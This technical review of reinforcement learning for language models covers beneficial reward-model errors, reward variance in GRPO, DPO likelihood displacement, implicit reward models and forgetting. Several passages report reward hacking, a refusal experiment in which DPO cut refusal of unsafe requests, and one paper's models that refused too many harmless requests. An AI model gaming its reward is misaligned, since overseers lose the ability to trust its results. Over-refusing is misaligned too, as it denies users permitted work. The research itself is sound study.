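If a less accurate reward model can teach faster, some of its errors must be harmless or useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, with Razin as last author, worked out which ones. They analysed a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax model, in which each answer's logit is a linear function of the parameters. In the simplest case, where raising one answer's logit does not directly affect the others, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

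π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward. A likely answer that is slightly above average can therefore grow faster than a rare one that is far above average.

One experiment had five possible answers: a rare one with reward 1, a common one with reward 0.8 and three with reward −1. The starting values show what happens if a proxy wrongly gives the common answer a reward of −1 too.

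| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Ground truth reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Initial logit growth, ground truth | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Initial logit growth, wrong proxy | 0.095 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

Under the ground truth reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best answer's, and the probability of the best answer falls at first. As the model concentrates on the mediocre answer, the reward variance collapses and training stalls. Under the wrong proxy, probability moves straight to the best answer.

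Reward variance before training is misleading here, because it is 0.82 under the ground truth and only 0.19 under the proxy, yet training is faster with the proxy. Low initial variance guarantees a slow start, but training that starts with high variance can still stall later.

Shang and colleagues proved that the time lost to a mediocre answer grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability q approaches zero. Training on the ground truth takes time at least on the order of q^(−14/13), while training on the proxy takes at most on the order of 1/q. The guaranteed ratio between the two grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is about 3 when q is one in a million, though the true ratio may be larger.

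The paper sorts scoring errors by their effect on the ground truth reward. Scoring a likely but mediocre answer too low can be beneficial. An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the model's average score, or if the model hardly ever gives that answer. Scoring a bad answer above the best one is harmful because it can lead to reward hacking. Giving a likely bad answer a middling score is also harmful, because training can stall on that answer. An error's effect also depends on how similar the answers are. When the best and mediocre answers are alike, learning one helps the model learn the other, so penalizing the mediocre answer can be harmful.

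Shang and colleagues used this to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the language model's average reward. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each and checked how well each measure predicted the gain in ground truth reward. The harm-aware version usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain than standard accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, so developers still have no reliable way to pick a reward model without running the training. Predictions were much worse when the researchers measured accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 instead of the training prompts.

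The theory also applies to partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. If one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both taught the model both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

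### Reward variance in other research

Much reinforcement learning on language models now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), as in the two-answer example. GRPO, a common policy gradient method, samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers in the group are right or all are wrong, the reward provides no signal. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G answers. With eight answers, it is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.01.

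According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a GRPO step on such a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the right and wrong answers. The standard deviation is 0.5 with four right answers out of eight, 0.33 with one, and zero with none. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its steps scale with the variance, which is 0.25 with four right answers and 0.11 with one. DAPO discards groups with no variance. If kept, such groups can still change the model through the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominated the updates in an experiment on 190 maths problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts.

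Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats reward variance as an estimate of how sharply the objective curves, and proves that under certain assumptions the division speeds up training by allowing larger steps where the objective is smoother. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division also amplifies noise, with a minimum error that grows as the variance shrinks. Reward models for image generators give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt, and *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the division, which magnifies tiny, spurious differences between those scores. The two positions are compatible because the division helps when small differences in reward are real and hurts when they are mostly noise.

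Other researchers use variance to choose prompts or change rewards. *MMR1* (2025), on models that reason about images and text, proves that the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to its reward variance, and favours prompts with higher variance. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also favours prompts likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, and its method beat a baseline while generating 48–57% fewer answers. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to tasks without a checkable answer, where a model grades against a list of criteria. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) builds directly on Razin's result by adjusting the rewards to increase their variance without changing their average or order.

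Variance does not explain every stall. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts on which a model improved slowly. On average, these prompts drew a mixture of right and wrong answers less often than the prompts the model learned. But 35 of them drew a mixture at least as often as the average learned prompt, and the model still improved slowly on them.

A fast rise in training reward is also an imperfect goal, because higher training reward does not always come with higher test accuracy. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing maths problems for training and found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later test accuracy. The selection method with the lowest training reward, 0.265, had the best results on two of the tests. Razin's experiments measured reward on the training prompts. Reward was nearly the same on held-out prompts from the same dataset,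 but that is a much easier test of generalization.

Independent studies support the claim that accuracy is not enough to judge a reward model, but the failures they report look more like reward hacking than slow training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. Training reward rose steadily with both, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score.

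Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, connected the speed of training to its direction. After a small training step, the average amount of any feature f in the answers, such as their length, changes by roughly

η · Cov(f, r),

where η is the step size and Cov(f, r) is the covariance between the feature and the reward among answers to the same prompt. If the feature is the reward itself, this is the reward variance. Variance therefore governs how fast the reward rises, and covariance what else changes along the way.

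Wang and colleagues tested this on a model of 1.7 billion parameters by changing how much weight its reward model gave to headings, lists and other features. They used samples taken before training to predict the effects. They got the direction right for all 20 changes where the forecast was consistent, and their predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in the main features after 200 steps. They could also predict which alterations would most widen the gap between the proxy reward and a better one, but only for about the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking of the alterations had reversed. The same reversal occurred when they gave all the reward models the same initial variance, so differences in variance did not cause it.

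## Unintended effects of fine-tuning

When reinforcement learning stalls, the model hardly changes. Razin's other papers from Princeton are mostly about training that lowers the loss but also changes the model in ways its developers did not intend. In the most striking case, training models to refuse dangerous requests made them refuse less often.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has widened the gap between the log-probability of the preferred answer, a, and that of the rejected answer, b:

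−log σ( β [ (a − b) − (a₀ − b₀) ] ),

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. Suppose the two log-probabilities start at −10 and −12 and end at −15 and −25. The gap grows from 2 to 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can minimize this loss just by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero. Small absolute changes are enough because the loss uses logarithms. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap as much as raising the preferred answer's from 0.4 to 0.8.

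Several groups had noticed that preferred answers often become less likely during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this "likelihood displacement" and asked which answers gain the lost probability, since a model's probabilities add up to one. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

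They found both kinds in a very simple experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in a single token. After a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
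|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe, variants of Sure |

Earlier explanations for displacement included limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, longer answers and the initial SFT. In these experiments, displacement occurred with a single training example and one-token answers, and also when the researchers skipped the initial SFT.

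They explain this by looking at how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token has its own vector, and the token's score, or logit, is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the difference can point in a very different direction from either one.

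As a made-up example in two dimensions, let No have the vector (2, 1), Never (3, 3) and Yes (−2, 0). No minus Never is (−1, −2). A step in that direction changes the logits of No, Never and Yes in proportion to −4, −9 and +2. The logit of No rises relative to that of Never, which lowers the loss, but only the logit of Yes increases.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and his colleagues defined the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

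CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖².

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. It also replaces a set of coefficients with 1, though they can be anywhere between −2 and 2. In practice, they were mostly positive.

The CHES score predicted displacement well in tests on two standard preference datasets. Razin and his coauthors ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits that turn one answer into the other, and the inner product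 of the answers' final embeddings.

### Training to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in safety training. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other answers and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. They trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts and held back the rest.

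Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never". DPO reduced the loss, but refusal rates on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. They fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, without the compromise with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

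Razin and his coauthors repeated the training with only the 5% of pairs that had the lowest CHES scores, and refusal rates no longer fell. They adjusted the scores for length because a long rejected answer tends to raise them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more than that, refusal rates fell again.

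Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest CHES scores, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. The judge's labels already identify those pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much CHES adds beyond simply removing them.

### Other explanations and remedies

Another explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the preferred answers are typical samples from the starting model π₀, the average of log(π/π₀) over those answers equals −KL(π₀‖π). This is never positive, so any change to the model lowers their average log-probability. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), some researchers concluded from this that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. That conclusion is too strong, because the preferred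 answers in the groups with low CHES scores became more likely.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which training that pushes down an already unlikely answer also lowers the probability of nearly all the others and raises that of the most likely one. The effect gets stronger as the rejected answer becomes less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise proves that probability can flow to the answer that was most likely at the start. But squeezing alone does not explain the OLMo result, where No was the most likely token and still lost nearly all its probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss has high curvature, and reduces it with an optimization method that favours flatter regions.

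Other remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new loss reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. The condition behind it has been proved necessary, but not yet proved sufficient. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preferred answers lost little probability when the loss included an SFT term, but the paper has no comparison without that term. It also cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

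Some critics argue that filtering wastes data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep pairs whose two answers are hard for the model to tell apart, but train on them without the DPO loss. Their method makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each change raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and combines the results into an update.

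In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs by how much the two answers' quality ratings differed. DPO worked worse on pairs with close ratings, but SFT on the preferred answers from those pairs improved the model. A method combining the two beat DPO on three benchmarks. However, a pair can have a high CHES score without close ratings, since a model can represent a good and a bad answer similarly.

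Their result does not contradict the refusal experiment either, because the three benchmarks measure general chat quality, where Razin and his colleagues think displacement may often be benign.

DPO can also improve safety. In *Suan* (2026), it made models much less harmful, but they also refused too many harmless requests and wrote worse answers. The training data may explain the difference from Razin's experiment, where most of the pairs contained two refusals.

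### Language models as reward models

DPO treats a language model's own probabilities as a reward. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ),

so an answer scores well if training has made it more likely. This is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model, the usual kind in RLHF, adds a scoring head to the network: a list of weights u that turns the hidden embedding h of the whole prompt and answer into a score, r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩. Developers can train both kinds from the same network, on the same pairs and with the same loss. Yet earlier studies had found that implicit reward models are often worse at ranking answers they have not seen. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a heavier reliance on the particular tokens in an answer.

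The analysis examines how one training step changes the score of an answer other than the preferred and rejected ones. With an explicit reward model, the score rises if the answer's hidden embedding aligns more with the preferred answer's than with the rejected one's. Hidden embeddings capture much of an answer's meaning, so the score of a reworded preferred answer usually rises too.

With an implicit reward model, the change also depends on a coefficient for every pair of positions in the two answers. The coefficient is positive if the tokens at those positions are identical, but it can be negative if they differ, especially when each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of "Certainly" can therefore lower the reward of "Absolutely".

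The difference is clearest when hidden embeddings are fixed and every answer is one token long. Training then changes only the vectors of the tokens in the training pairs. Any two tokens outside those pairs keep equal rewards, so the implicit model's accuracy on them stays at chance (50%). An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the hidden embeddings separate good answers from bad.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which counted as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models were ranking the reworded answers backwards, since simply failing to learn the meaning would have left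 them near 50%.

The gap was smaller on realistic data. The researchers trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either general chat or maths. The rewording tests for the chat models used paraphrases and translations into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were maths and code. The rewording test for the maths models used a different set of maths answers.

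| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones when models trained on chat data scored maths and code. The token theory predicts that explicit models should have no advantage there, but it does not explain why they did worse. Explicit models spread their scores further apart, which raises reward variance and so should speed up reinforcement learning.

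Razin and his colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them. This counters a rival explanation, that implicit reward models have a harder task because raising an answer's reward also raises its probability. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a billion and δ equals β, it need not exceed about three in a billion.

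They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward model recognized them with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but did not generate a single correct one. This rules out the difficulty of generating answers as the explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy, though it could still help explain why language models trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF.

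### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can also make a model worse at others. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested them on the other tasks as well as maths and safety. For SFT they used correct answers from a larger model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A negative loss means that the model improved slightly on the other tasks.

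| Trained on | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss on others | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Theory seemed to predict the opposite. SFT minimizes KL(π*‖π), where π* is the ideal model and π is the model being trained. This measure averages over the ideal model's answers, so it heavily penalizes π for giving any of them too little probability. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), which averages over π's own answers, so π can stop producing some good answers without a large penalty.

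Chen and colleagues examined this with bell curves, letting one peak of the ideal distribution stand for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, training had to move it off the old knowledge, and reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. When the model started with two peaks, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other in place, while SFT drew probability away from the old peak. Even with two peaks, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting if the new task was very far from the second peak. Real language models are arguably more like the two-peak case because they have many abilities.

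Further experiments suggested that GRPO forgot little mainly because it trains on the model's own samples, known as on-policy data. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little.

The samples also have to be refreshed during training. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each epoch largely prevented it. This takes less compute than sampling at every step, as reinforcement learning does. The models in the refusal experiment also trained on answers they had generated before training, but displacement still occurred.

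In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, both in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and in a model that controls a simulated robot. They too attribute this to on-policy data. Training a model only on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that also used another model's wrong answers caused about as much as SFT.

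Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model, which they proved for a simplified setting. They measured closeness by KL(π₀‖π) on prompts from the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would move the model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so on-policy data is not the only way to stay close to the starting model.

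Distance predicted forgetting less well in *Retaining by Doing*, where the correlation between them was 0.52. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers moved it further than SFT on its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but reduced its scores on other tasks by less (28.9 points against 34.6). The 0.52 is not directly comparable with the 71% because it combines different models and tasks, and the distances on the arithmetic puzzle were often many times larger than on the others. But distance alone cannot explain the Llama result, which involves a single model and task.
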